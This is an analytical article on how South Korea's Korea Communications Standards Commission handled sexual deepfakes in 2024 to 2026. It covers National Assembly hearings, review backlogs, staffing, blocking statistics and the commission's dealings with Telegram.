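# South Korea's National Assembly and the Korea Communications Standards Commission: the 2024 questioning over sexual deepfakes

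## The commission, its powers and the 2024 hearings

In the autumn of 2024, members of South Korea's National Assembly questioned the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) about sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos that use a real person's face or body without consent. The deepfakes were spreading mainly through the messaging app Telegram. The KCSC reviews broadcast and online content and asks platforms and internet providers to remove or block illegal material. Lawmakers disputed whether its review was too slow, whether it had neglected Telegram, and whether the fault lay with its chairman, Ryu Hee-rim, or with its vacant seats.

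Ryu took the witness's oath on 21 October 2024 before the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. It was the first parliamentary audit of the Standards Commission alone. Most of the morning was spent on matters other than sexual deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee holds first-ever solo audit of the Korea Communications Commission*. Roh Jong-myeon of the Democratic Party, then the main opposition, refused to recognise Ryu as chairman and asked him to remove his nameplate. Lee Hoon-gi, of the same party, raised allegations that Ryu had used family and acquaintances to file complaints against news outlets. Han Min-su asked why Ryu had hurried a review of a video showing the president's wife receiving a luxury bag. Park Chung-kwon of the People Power Party, the ruling party of President Yoon Suk Yeol, blamed the opposition for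 not recommending commissioners.

On deepfakes, the newspaper reported only that both parties were expected to press for countermeasures. This midday report does not establish whether members asked about deepfakes that afternoon, or whether the committee questioned the commission again at its closing audit session. The Assembly's minutes would settle both points.

The deepfakes had come to wide public attention in August. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (Baek and Park, 2025), a study for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation, describes a case centred on Seoul National University that came out in the first half of the year, followed by one at Inha University in August and a series in schools. *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) lists students, teachers, soldiers and journalists among the targets. By 6 September the Education Ministry had counted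 434 reports from schools and 617 victims, 588 of them students. Police received 156 reports in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 964 in 2024. Baek and Park give 964 as the figure for the whole year, but The Korea Times' *Telegram designates child protection officer to respond to sexually exploitative materials* gives the same number for the period up to October, so the full-year total was probably higher. Recorded crimes, which are counted separately, rose from 168 in 2023 to 550 in 2024; Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 565, against 32 in 2020. The counts of reports and recorded crimes do not match (in 2021 there were 259 recorded crimes but 156 reports), but both more than tripled between 2023 and 2024.

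### Two commissions with similar names

The Standards Commission is easy to confuse with the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), and the English headline on the October audit mistakenly names the KCC. The KCC was the regulator until a new body replaced it in October 2025. According to the English text held by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the KCC's founding Act made it a central administrative agency under the president, responsible for regulating broadcasting and communications and protecting users.

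The Standards Commission judged individual items, such as a programme, a web page or a video. It took down or blocked about 200,000 items of online content a year, according to Open Net Korea's *Internet Censorship by the KCSC, Is It Okay as It Is?* (2024). Open Net Korea, which campaigns for free expression online, also argues that the government and ruling party have dominated the commission since its founding.

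That complaint is about how members are appointed. The president appoints all nine. Three are the president's own choice, the Speaker of the Assembly recommends three after consulting the parties' floor leaders, and the relevant standing committee recommends the other three. Digital Today reported this rule in March 2026 for the Standards Commission's successor, and earlier appointments are consistent with it. In 2021 two science committee nominees filled the last two seats, six months late, as Cha reported in *5th Bangsimwi Delayed Launch After 6 Months*. A president whose party also controls some of the Assembly's six nominations can therefore expect a majority.

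On 23 July 2024 Yoon filled his own three seats with a lawyer, a professor and Ryu. That afternoon, they and two members backed by the ruling party elected Ryu chairman, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ryu Heerim Reappointed as Chair of the Communications Standards Commission*. The newspaper's account of the October audit wrongly dates the vote to 5 July, before Yoon made the three appointments.

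### From a report to a block

A sexual deepfake case reaches the Standards Commission when the victim or another person reports it, or when the commission's own monitoring staff find it. An amendment of October 2024 also requires the police to ask the commission to delete sexual exploitation material that involves minors.

Staff then check the item against the law. The general power comes from Article 44-7 of the Network Act, which forbids the distribution of obscene material. Baek and Park list the narrower categories that the commission's digital sex crime reviewers handled: illegally filmed sexual footage, sexual deepfakes, comparable violations of a person's image, and information that exposes a victim's identity.

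Official statistics often group deepfakes with illegal filming as "digital sex crime" material, so totals for that category include more than deepfakes. Between January and July 2024, the commission made 42,407 correction requests for digital sex crime material. Of these, 6,434, or about 15 percent, concerned deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations Amid Rising 'Deepfake' Crimes*.

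The commission can ask a platform to delete an item voluntarily before any formal review. The members make formal decisions, and until September 2025 a digital sex crime subcommittee handled sexual deepfake cases. Under the enforcement decree, in the translation held by CYRILLA, a subcommittee has at most five members. The chairman must convene a regular meeting of the full commission twice a month, and can call extra meetings when he thinks them necessary or when a third of the sitting members ask. Neither rule sets a quorum or establishes whether members may vote electronically between meetings, both of which affect how fast review can go.

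If the members find a deepfake illegal, the commission issues a correction request. A Korean platform or hosting company can delete it. When the host is abroad, the commission asks Korean internet providers to block access, but people outside the country can still view it.

The Seoul Administrative Court's judgment *시정요구 처분 취소 청구의 소* (2017) concerns a correction request that the commission sent in March 2016 to nine network operators, including KT, SK Telecom and LG Uplus, to block a website on North Korean technology. Martyn Williams, a British citizen living in the United States, sued. In April 2017 the court annulled the block and ordered the commission to pay the costs. A correction request is therefore an official act that a court can strike down.

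Blocking has been far more common than deletion. According to 2020 figures in Koo's *Rep. Heo Eun-ah*, only 148 of the 68,172 digital sex crime items the commission had reviewed (0.2 percent) were deleted, all of them on domestic servers. The figures are old and cover more than deepfakes, so they cannot give the deletion rate for 2024, but they show why a large number of correction requests is weak evidence that the material has been removed. The commission's successor still uses blocking. In August 2026, it blocked 64 sites that generate AI pornography or deepfakes, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지* (2026).

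The Communications Commission, a separate body, handled enforcement and could issue its own order and pursue criminal prosecution if a company failed to carry out a correction request. Its acting chairman, Kim Tae-kyu, described these powers to lawmakers on 28 August 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kim Taegyu "Considering Mandatory Measures to Delete and Prevent Distribution of Illegal Telegram Footage"*.

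### The hearings of August and September

Kim was speaking at a full meeting of the Science and Broadcasting Committee. He acknowledged that Telegram runs secret chat rooms but said some of its areas are open to the public. His commission would examine whether it could impose duties in those areas to delete illegal footage and stop its distribution. He was warier of heavier responsibilities for platforms in general, which he thought might conflict with fundamental rights. Ryu attended a meeting on deepfakes at the Standards Commission the same day and appears in Reuters' footage for *South Korean media watchdog pledges to counter illegal deepfake contents* (2024).

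A week later, on 4 September, the Gender Equality and Family Committee held an emergency hearing. The main witness was Shin Young-sook, the vice minister running the Gender Equality Ministry while it had no minister. Much of the criticism concerned a lack of coordination. Kim Nam-hee of the Democratic Party said that the ministry helps victims to get material deleted but cannot legally force platforms to act. According to her figures in Jung (2024), *South Korea lawmakers blame lack of control tower behind surge in deepfake sex crimes*, requests made through the ministry's support centre from the start of 2020 to June 2024 covered 938,651 items of deepfakes and similar content, of which 269,917 were still online. Because these requests went through the ministry, the figures are of little use for judging the Standards Commission's own record.

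Kim said at the hearing that the ministry had written to the Communications Commission to ask for measures, and that the Communications Commission had simply forwarded the letter to the Standards Commission. The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly's Women and Family Committee Holds Emergency Inquiry on 'Deepfake Sexual Crimes'* also reports that she asked Um Yeol, a Science Ministry official, whether he knew that his ministry could inspect companies such as Google and that failing to prevent the distribution of illegal footage could bring fines. He answered yes to both, and agreed that his ministry should act first to keep such videos out of search results. Kim's complaint is fair if the letter was handled as she described, because a body that could issue orders had passed the matter to one that could only make requests.

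Suh Bum-soo of the People Power Party also said agencies were failing to work together, though he wanted the prime minister's policy coordination office to take a stronger role. Lee Dal-hee, from the same party, criticized the ministry's teaching videos, saying deepfakes took up 10 or 20 seconds out of ten minutes.

The forum of 5 September was less confrontational. The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Unite After a Long Time* credits Choi Hyung-doo of the People Power Party with a leading role in organising it. Choi Min-hee, the Democratic Party lawmaker who chaired the Science and Broadcasting Committee, and her party colleague Kim Hyun promised to cooperate. Choi Min-hee cited a survey in which about 53 percent of deepfake pornography victims worldwide were Korean. The figure matches a count of online material that Security Hero, an American security company, made in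 2023, before the wave of deepfakes in Korean schools.

The Standards Commission sent Lee Dong-su, director of its digital sex crime bureau. He announced a meeting with global platform operators for the following month and said the commission was preparing letters asking 11 of them to cooperate. He also spoke of continued work with regulators in Britain and Australia and with internet hotlines in the Netherlands and France.

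Shin Young-gyu, a director at the Communications Commission, made the most concrete remark about the Standards Commission's capacity. He said it had too few people on monitoring and that doubling them would make prompt processing possible. The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms Next Month* gives no staffing or processing figures from him, so this was an official's judgement rather than a measurement.

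Others on the panel doubted that more staff would be enough. Lee Hae-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, wanted platforms to look for the material themselves instead of waiting for victims to report it. Heo Wook of Meta Korea, replying for the industry, said his company was already deleting enough. Lee Kyung-hwa, who heads a parents' monitoring group, asked whether users were satisfied with the results of what officials called rapid processing.

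Legislation moved faster than the audit. On 23 September the Gender Equality and Family Committee approved tougher penalties and more support for victims, with votes from both sides (Daum, *Vote set for bill to toughen deepfake sex crime penalties*, 2024). By the end of the year the Assembly had made it a crime to watch a sexual deepfake, or to make one even without intending to distribute it.

### What an audit can compel

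The parliamentary audit (*gukjeong gamsa*) is the Assembly's yearly questioning of public bodies, in which each standing committee covers its own field. In 2024, 17 committees audited 802 organisations between 7 October and 1 November, according to Lee's *Ruling and oppositions parties spar with each other during 22nd National Assembly's first inspection* (2024). Deepfakes came up in other committees too. Members of the Public Administration and Security Committee questioned the police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, complained of a shortage of specialist investigators, and urged him to speed up South Korea's entry into the Budapest Convention, the international treaty on cybercrime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[2024 National Audit] Deepfake Sexual Crime Investigation Criticized* (2024).

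A committee can summon witnesses, put them under oath and confront them with records. On 21 October, for instance, Han Min-su based his questions on material his office had obtained about Ryu's instructions to a bureau director. But a promise made under questioning does not have the force of an order, and changing the commission's legal powers requires a bill. The Assembly has more power over the head of the Communications Commission. Under the Act as CYRILLA reproduces it, the Assembly can impeach the head for breaking the law in office.

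A committee also cannot count on getting answers. The Science and Broadcasting Committee had planned to audit the two commissions together on 7 October, and gave the Standards Commission its own day only after Ryu and others stayed away from a hearing on 30 September. On 23 October 2025 Ryu, by then the former chairman, appeared before the committee but refused to take the oath. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Korea Communications Standards Commission Chairman Ryu Heerim Appears at National Assembly* explains that witnesses may withhold testimony that could lead to the prosecution or conviction of themselves or a relative. Ryu invoked this rule over the alleged complaint scheme, which the police were investigating for a second time. The rule would not ordinarily excuse a chairman from explaining how long a deepfake had waited for review.

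## Whether the commission reviewed deepfakes too slowly

Critics who thought the Standards Commission too slow pointed out that its cases had grown much faster than its staff. The commission handled 1,913 sexual deepfake cases in 2021 and 3,574 the year after. The count then doubled to 7,187 in 2023 and more than tripled to 23,107 in 2024. Between 2021 and 2025, the staff reviewing digital sex crime material grew from eight people to nine. Cho In-cheol, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained these figures for the 2025 parliamentary audit, and Asia Economy's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant* reported them that September. Cho wanted the government to expand the monitoring system as soon as possible.

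Critics had less evidence in 2024 itself. Shin Young-gyu of the Communications Commission said that too few people were monitoring. Han Min-su's question about the hurried review of a video of the president's wife also implied that the standards commission could move fast when its leaders wanted to.

The average daily caseload rose from 136 cases in 2020 to 347 in 2024. If the commission had nine reviewers in 2024, as it did in 2025, each had about 39 cases a day, or one every 12 minutes of an eight-hour day. Eight people sharing the 2020 caseload would have had 17 each.

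These averages must cover all digital sex crime material, not only deepfakes, because 23,107 deepfake cases in a year come to fewer than 100 per working day. The 42,407 correction requests from January to July 2024 are consistent with this, at about 290 per working day. The twelvefold rise in Asia Economy's headline therefore overstates the growth in the reviewers' work. Their work grew about two and a half times, which is still a heavy increase for a team that gained one person.

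### The measures of 28 August 2024

Ryu had promised more staff before most of this criticism. At the commission's emergency meeting on 28 August 2024, he said it would add people to monitor social media and quickly find and remove illegal deepfakes. He also promised a partnership with the platforms to develop further measures, according to Reuters. Its account of the pledge gives no headcount or deadline. A second Reuters report, *South Korea to ask Telegram, other social media firms to help tackle* (2024), adds that the authorities would ask platforms to help more actively with deleting and blocking content.

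Ryu's promise was about monitors, who look for material, while Cho's nine employees review it. That number therefore does not prove that Ryu broke his promise. But unless platforms deleted the material first, extra monitors would have sent more cases to about the same number of reviewers.

The number of cases climbed steeply after the pledge. By the end of July 2024 the commission had made 6,434 correction requests for deepfakes, about 920 a month. Subtracting these from the year's total leaves about 16,700 for August to December, or about 3,300 a month. The pace held into 2025. MLex's *AI evolution leads to surge in deepfake sex-crime video cases* (2025) reports 9,443 removal requests from January to March, up 167 percent on a year earlier.

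The commission handled 3,300 deepfakes a month in the autumn, up from 920 a month before August, with almost no more reviewers. This is the best evidence in its favour, but it also means that a shortage of reviewers does not easily explain the lower earlier figure. The wave of cases in schools must account for part of the rise, and extra monitoring may account for more. Without a count of the reports coming in, there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from faster work and how much from a larger problem.

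### Cases handled and cases waiting

Some English coverage presents the yearly figures as a backlog. Yonhap's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (October 2026) described more than 17,000 deepfake videos as "pending review". Yonhap's Korean report, *끊이지 않는 딥페이크 성범죄물…8개월만에 작년 심의 건수 추월* (Yoo, 2026), labels the same figures *simui geonsu*, the number of reviews, and calls the yearly totals *siljeok*, a word for results achieved. Asia Economy labelled the yearly figures both as correction requests and as cases reviewed.

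The difference matters for judging speed, because faster work would raise the commission's count of reviews and shrink its queue. Anyone who mistakes the count for the size of the queue will therefore see an improvement as a failure. A correction request is a decision to act, and a count of reviews can also include cases in which the members took no action, but a pending case has no decision yet. The English report also gives its figure for January to August, whereas a queue is measured on a particular day.

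The commission has previously disclosed how large its review queue grew while it waited for new members. They should have taken office at the end of January 2021, but politicians had not finished recommending them. On 31 March, the commission told reporters that 70,000 reviews of online content were pending, as Cha reported in *Controversy Over the Delayed Launch of the 5th Term*. That figure covered all types of content, including false claims about Covid-19 vaccines.

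Press accounts of the 2024 caseload give neither the number of deepfake cases awaiting a decision on any date nor the time between a victim's report and the members' vote. Asia Economy inferred from the workload that backlogs were inevitable. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell from it whether a victim waited a day or a month. Measuring the wait would require the commission to release the dates when each report arrived and when the members decided the case.

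Figures that Kim Nam-hee presented on 4 September 2024 showed that 28.8 percent of the items the Gender Equality Ministry's victim support centre had asked platforms to delete were still online. Jung Min-kyung notes that some were on services outside Korean jurisdiction. This share measures failed deletions and does not show how long cases waited at the Standards Commission.

The support centre had a similar staffing problem. Its staff had stayed at 39, eight of them part-time, for four years while its caseload rose from about 156,000 to 243,000, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Rising deepfake cases, stagnant police funding fuel public criticism over legal measures* (2024). The newspaper calls this a 156 percent increase, but its figures show a 56 percent increase. The ministry's budget for fighting online sex crime was also due to fall by 31.5 percent in 2025, to 841 million won.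 The police had added 32 people to their digital sex crime unit since 2019, while recorded digital sex crimes doubled to 20,127.

Shortages in several agencies make it harder to blame the commission's managers alone. On 4 September, members of both parties criticised weak coordination. The prime minister's policy coordination office had already set up a cross-government task force, which first met on 30 August. Shin Young-sook, the acting minister, answered the committee with a general promise of "full efforts" to stop the spread of deepfakes and support victims.

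### The missing months of 2025

The figures for 2025 suggest a more serious problem than slow review, which is that the commission stopped reviewing deepfakes after August. In September 2025 Asia Economy reported 15,808 deepfake cases up to August, and in October 2026 Yoo gave the same number as the total for all of 2025. Both can be right only if the commission reviewed no deepfakes from September to December.

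The counts can be broken down into monthly averages, assuming that the commission counted removal requests, correction requests and reviews in much the same way. The double labelling of the series suggests that it did, but does not prove it.

| Period | Deepfake cases | Average per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| January to July 2024 | 6,434 | 919 |
| August to December 2024 | 16,673 | 3,335 |
| January to March 2025 | 9,443 | 3,148 |
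| April to August 2025 | 6,365 | 1,273 |
| September to December 2025 | 0, if both reports are right | 0 |
| January to June 2026 | 15,179 | 2,530 |
| July and August 2026 | 2,199 | 1,100 |

The commission's deepfake reviews slowed to about 1,300 a month from April to August 2025, less than half the first-quarter pace. On 26 September, ZDNet Korea quoted in a headline a complaint that more than 7,000 digital sex crime reports had come in and that the commission had been unable to respond.

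The main alternative is that someone preparing the 2026 data copied the old partial figure and mislabeled it as a full year. The total for 2024 changed from 23,107 in the first release to 23,109 in the second, which suggests that the commission had compiled the series again. But a typing error could also explain a difference of two, so this is only weak evidence against a mistaken label.

A fall in the amount of illegal material might explain some of the drop from 2024. Kim Hyun-ah (2026) reported for Edaily that Naver, Google, Kakao, Meta and other large internet companies deleted or blocked about 141,000 items of illegal sexual material in 2025, down 22.2 percent. The government attributed the decline to the companies' systems for preventing distribution. But a gradual decline would not leave the commission's count unchanged for four months, especially after deepfake removal requests more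 than doubled in the first quarter.

The most likely explanation is that the commission stopped reviewing cases. A lack of members would be enough to cause this, because staff cannot issue a correction request without the members' decision. The 2021 backlog built up the same way. The case counts do not confirm the cause or show the date review stopped.

If the September complaint was accurate, the queue of 7,000 reports would have taken about four weeks to clear at 2024's daily pace, and it would have kept growing while the halt lasted. Staff could still ask platforms to delete material voluntarily, but a victim whose images were on an uncooperative foreign site needed a formal decision before Korean internet providers would block access.

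### The staffing promise in 2026

The Standards Commission's successor was reviewing material again in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had made 33,869 correction requests for digital sex crime material, including 18,604 for illegally filmed footage, according to ZDNet Korea's *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (2026). The article gives 16,179 for deepfakes, but 15,179 would match both its total and the 44.8 percent share it reports.

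By the end of August, deepfake cases had reached 17,378, 9.9 percent more than in all of 2025. The monthly average was about 2,170, compared with roughly 1,930 in 2024. Most of the cases were handled in the first half of the year, and some of those may have been left over from the autumn. In July and August the average fell to about 1,100 a month, and neither report explains the drop. Lee Yeon-hee, the Democratic Party lawmaker who released the figures, used them to call for a close check of how the authorities were responding.

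On 28 August 2026, two years after Ryu's pledge, the commission's successor announced its first reorganisation. It turned the digital sex crime bureau into a larger department that would also handle gambling, drugs and other illegal material through electronic review, which does not require members to meet in person. Defamation and other cases that need discussion would still go to face-to-face meetings. A single digital sex crime team would handle each case from the first report to the emergency response, work that several units had shared. ZDNet Korea also reported plans to support the reviewers with artificial intelligence and automation.

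The critics' complaint about procedure had some substance, since the commission's successor itself expected a single team to help victims sooner. The successor also said it would expand its organisation and workforce, but ZDNet Korea gave no headcount for the new team, so it is unclear whether there are now more reviewers than the nine in 2025.

The successor also relied more on deletion without formal review. Platforms acted voluntarily on 18,643 items in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. This can spare a victim the wait for a vote if the platform cooperates.

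Kim Byung-joon, who leads the team responsible for preventing the spread of sexual deepfakes, told a forum in August 2026 that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests and that there is no practical way to compel them. The remaining option is to block the material, but Jung Min-ho (2026) explains in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* that the original can then spread again through foreign servers. Faster review would therefore block the material sooner but would not remove the original.

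Operators can also get around a block by moving a site to a new address. The government examined 34,628 illegal sites that the victim support centre had recorded since 2018 and found 6,683 still running. People in South Korea could open 3,832 of them over an ordinary connection, according to iNews24's *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설* (2026). Under a plan published on 20 August 2026, the commission's review of one site would also cover identical or similar sites. The gender equality minister would gain an emergency power to ask telecom companies directly to block sites that keep refusing to delete material. Both proposals would shorten or bypass the commission's review, which suggests the government thought the review delayed action against sites that keep reappearing.

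Ko Kwang-heon, chairman of the commission's successor, faced the National Assembly's audit on 12 October 2026. Yoo reports that Ko promised to limit the harm from illegal footage and deepfakes and to make deletion and blocking more effective on foreign platforms. The promise, as Yoo reports it, included no time limit for reviewing a case.

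## Whether the commission had neglected Telegram

Lee Hae-min, a Science and Broadcasting Committee member from the Rebuilding Korea Party, a small opposition party, argued that the Standards Commission should have sought Telegram's cooperation years before the 2024 deepfake wave. The Asia Business Daily's English account of her findings, *Despite Experiencing the 'N번방' Case, 방심위 Failed to Seek Cooperation from Telegram*, gives her party as the Justice Party. That must be a translation error, because the Justice Party lost all its seats in the April 2024 election.

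### Contact with Telegram after the Nth Room case

Lee's argument starts from the Nth Room case, the sexual exploitation of women and girls in Telegram chat rooms that began to come to light in late 2019. Cho Ju-bin, who ran one of the rooms, threatened dozens of victims, forced them to film themselves and distributed the footage.

The commission keeps a list of foreign platforms that have said they are willing to act on its correction requests. In January 2020 the list consisted of Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X. TikTok, Tumblr, Pinterest, Medium, Wix and Wattpad later brought it to eleven. The commission told Lee that it first asked Telegram about joining in October 2022, and that Telegram did not reply. That request came nearly three years after the case was revealed, though the newspaper calls the delay two years.

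The commission approached Telegram after setting up an international cooperation division in 2022. The division's creation only partly explains the timing, since the commission already had five foreign companies on its list before then.

The delay's effect on victims is less clear. Platforms on the list complied with an average of 88.46 percent of correction requests over five years, and The Asia Business Daily infers that joining the list can by itself reduce the spread of illegal material. But companies that agree to join probably already delete what the commission reports. Telegram ignored the invitation in 2022 and might well have ignored one in 2020.

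Lee also complained that the government had taken five years just to find Telegram's email address and still had no telephone line to the company. The commission had no alternative when Telegram left an email unanswered. Email itself could work, since five of the eleven cooperating platforms also dealt with the commission that way.

In its defence, the commission said it had also been sending Telegram voluntary removal requests, and gave an example from February 2020. Koo reports in *KCSC Deletes 133 Telegram Group Chats* that staff had been monitoring Telegram rooms since mid-January and had reported 133 of them to the company in about 20 requests. The headline is wrong, because Telegram deleted only 87 of the rooms (65.4 percent, misprinted as 63.5 in The Asia Business Daily). The other 46 went to the digital sex crime subcommittee for formal review, and the commission then blocked access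 to them.

According to Koo's *Measures Against 'Sexual Exploitation' in Nth Room Case*, the commission had acted against 215 rooms on Telegram and the chat service Discord by late March 2020. According to Kang's *The State Found Nothing"... Ruling and Opposition Parties Criticize Government*, members of both main parties criticised the government's late response at a committee meeting on 25 March, which the commission's chairman at the time, Kang Sang-hyun, attended.

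The commission therefore did not ignore Telegram after the Nth Room case, and it had some way of reaching the company well before it obtained a dedicated address. In 2020, Telegram removed about two thirds of the rooms that the commission named, which weakens the idea that approaching the company was pointless.

Lee's charge is much stronger for the years that followed, when the commission had seen that Telegram would sometimes respond but did little to build on this. The commission gave no count of voluntary requests after February 2020. Its formal correction requests for digital sex crime material on Telegram numbered 28 in 2021, 59 in 2022, 161 in 2023 and 78 in the first seven months of 2024. It could not confirm how much of the original material Telegram had deleted.

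### Few blocks on Telegram

Kim Nam-hee of the Democratic Party obtained separate figures for deepfakes. The commission blocked 13 on Telegram in 2022, 38 in 2023 and 34 from January to July 2024. On X it blocked 484, 354 and 171 over the same periods. The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram Access Block Measures Remain Limited to Dozens Over Several Years* reports that Kim wanted more monitoring staff and faster blocking.

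A commission official replied that many distributors on Telegram disappear before a block takes effect. They close the room ("blow it up") or move its members to a backup room (a "shelter").

This account of how the rooms work is plausible, and it explains why blocking suits Telegram badly. It also partly supports Kim's point, since the commission was too late for any room that closed before it could be blocked. To show how many rooms closed before it acted, the commission would have to publish the number of Telegram rooms reported to it and the number that had closed by the time staff or members acted.

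The comparison with X also has a weakness, because a monitoring team that put the same effort into both platforms would still find more on X. Anyone can search public posts on X, whereas many Telegram rooms admit only people with a link or an invitation.

### Where the commission found the material

Lee Hoon-gi, also of the Democratic Party, made nearly the opposite complaint on 4 October 2024, when he released the commission's figures for January to July and argued that deepfakes on Telegram were only a small part of the problem. Of the 42,407 correction requests for digital sex crime material, 42,138 concerned overseas illegal sites and file-sharing sites and only 78 concerned Telegram, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes, Telegram Is Just the Tip of the Iceberg*. The newspaper added that the commission's measures were still limited to Telegram, and reported calls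 for equally strong action against the other sites.

Putting Lee's figures beside Kim Nam-hee's shows how the mix of material differed between platforms.

| Where the commission found the item, January to July 2024 | Correction requests | Deepfakes among them | Deepfake share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overseas illegal and file-sharing sites | 42,138 | about 6,229 | 15% |
| X | 188 | 171 | 91% |
| Telegram | 78 | 34 | 44% |
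| Naver | 3 | not reported | |

The figure of 6,229 is the total for all deepfakes, 6,434, minus the counts for X and Telegram. The article on Kim's figures assigns the whole 6,434 to file-sharing and other sites, but its numbers for 2022 and 2023 match the commission's totals for all platforms, so the label is almost certainly wrong. The total for false sexual videos in Lee's data is slightly higher, at 6,542. That number and the 35,865 requests for illegally filmed footage add up to exactly 42,407, so the extra 108 may be items from smaller categories.

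Lee was right that most of the commission's formal work was elsewhere. Illegally filmed footage made up about 85 percent of the requests, and the people in it needed help as much as the victims of deepfakes did. But his figures are much weaker evidence of where deepfakes spread, because the 99 percent share for overseas sites mainly describes illegal filming, a different offence that did not cause the alarm in August.

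Even among deepfakes alone, though, Telegram accounted for only about half a percent of requests. A stronger reason to doubt these figures is that the commission counted what its reviewers found, and they could find far more on an open website than in a closed chat room. Michigan Public (2024) reported that much of what outsiders knew about the victims in September 2024 came from journalists and activists who had monitored some of the rooms. The commission also recorded where it found a copy, which may not be where someone first shared it. A single request could also cover more than one image, since the requests of February 2020 each concerned whole rooms, which could hold many images.

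Later figures suggest that deepfakes of celebrities were overrepresented in the commission's cases. In the first half of 2026, Korean entertainers such as pop idols were the largest group of victims in its successor's deepfake cases, according to ZDNet Korea. Fans and strangers may look for such videos on public sites, whereas a fake image of a schoolgirl interests mainly people who know her, and they can share it in a small private room that no reviewer enters. If the 2024 cases had a similar mix, the commission's count would have missed much of the harm behind the school cases.

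### What the authorities could compel

The Standards Commission could not force Telegram to delete anything, because platforms do not have to comply with its correction requests. On 28 August 2024, Kim Tae-kyu told lawmakers about powers to order and prosecute, but those powers belonged to his Communications Commission.

That arrangement has a practical gap. When Korean internet providers block an item on a foreign service, they fulfill the correction request, so Telegram has not disobeyed anything that an order could enforce. In Lee Hae-min's figures, the requests are described as made to Telegram itself, so it is not certain who received them. But Kim did not mention any order that his commission had already issued against the company.

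Four years before Kim offered to examine duties for Telegram's public areas, the Assembly had responded to the Nth Room case with a law that made internet companies responsible for keeping illegal footage from spreading. Han Sang-hyuk, then chair of the Communications Commission, ruled out using the law to monitor group chats, which he said would undermine constitutional values. He proposed rewards for people who reported secret rooms and promised stronger enforcement against overseas operators such as Telegram, according to Lee and Koo in *Hansanghyuk "N번방 Prevention Law, Censorship of 'Private Conversations' Is Absolutely Unacceptable"*.

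Kim's answer in 2024 therefore kept Han's distinction between public and private rooms. He was still studying whether duties could apply to the public ones, which suggests that the promised enforcement had not got far. The Communications Commission was more responsible for this failure than the Standards Commission, which had no such enforcement powers.

Kim's caution about heavier duties for platforms had supporters outside the government. Open Net Korea's *Recap of The Debate "Is It Okay To Use Telegram"* (2024) reports that its researcher Kyoungmi Oh opposed blocking Telegram nationwide if it refused to remove material. She argued that a block would cut off much lawful speech along with a few illegal items, and would harm civic groups, including women's organisations, that had moved to Telegram to escape censorship on the Korean messenger KakaoTalk. She cited Brazil, where the Supreme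 Court overturned an order blocking WhatsApp. She also warned against giving administrative bodies the power to force removals, citing the Standards Commission under Ryu as an example of overreach.

These are good arguments against shutting down a whole service, but they are weaker against an order to delete one video. Oh herself accepted that deepfakes of real people are illegal and that Korean law requires platforms to remove illegal content as soon as they learn of it. But a company abroad can decline to obey, so in practice the result depended largely on whether Telegram chose to cooperate.

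### Telegram's change in September 2024

On 1 September, within days of the August hearings, the Standards Commission asked Telegram to delete 25 videos urgently, and on 3 September it announced that the company had removed them all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram deletes 25 urgent removal requests from KCSC... Also conveys an apology*. Telegram's East Asia representative apologised for what the company called miscommunication and gave the commission an email address to use, The Korea Times' *Telegram apologizes for handling of deepfake porn content in Korea* reports.

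In their first exchanges, Telegram mistook the Standards Commission for the Communications Commission and got the chairman's name wrong, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Hold Practical Talks with Telegram Soon*. But by 11 September, Telegram had deleted all 75 items the Standards Commission had sent it since 5 September.

Commission and Telegram officials met in person on 27 and 28 September, Telegram's first such meeting with a South Korean government agency. Ryu announced the results on 30 September, the day he stayed away from the Science and Broadcasting Committee's hearing. Telegram had promised "zero tolerance" of illegal content, including deepfakes and material involving prostitution, drugs and gambling, and said it would delete such content promptly at the commission's request. The two sides agreed to add a second hotline with staff always on call and to hold regular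 working-level talks. Telegram also promised to consult the police and the Communications Commission.

Lee Dong-su, the director of the digital sex crime bureau, told The Asia Business Daily that the commission had asked Telegram to delete 148 videos between 3 and 25 September, and that Telegram had deleted all of them (*Changed Telegram Meets with Korea Communications Standards Commission*). The slowest removal took 36 hours, according to Digital Journal. Lee Dong-su said his staff could now reach the company by mobile phone and video call as well as email, which addressed much of Lee Hae-min's complaint. Lee Dong-su would not name the Telegram official at the first meeting or say where it was held, and the two sides had set no date for a second.

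In about three weeks, the commission sent Telegram requests about 148 videos, nearly twice as many as it had made about the platform in the previous seven months, when it averaged 11 a month. Its earlier defence that rooms vanish before anyone can act cannot fully explain the low earlier figures if staff could find this many videos in September while they were still online. Public alarm must have caused part of the increase by bringing in more reports, and a voluntary request for one video is easier to send than a formal decision is to make. Still, the commission could evidently have made more requests once it had a contact at Telegram who answered.

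It is unclear whether the commission brought about that change. French authorities had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August, and South Korean police had opened a preliminary investigation into whether the company abetted deepfake crimes. Telegram had ignored the commission's approach in October 2022, before the arrest and the investigation. The commission deserves credit for pressing for a hotline in late August, but Telegram had strong reasons of its own to look cooperative at the time.

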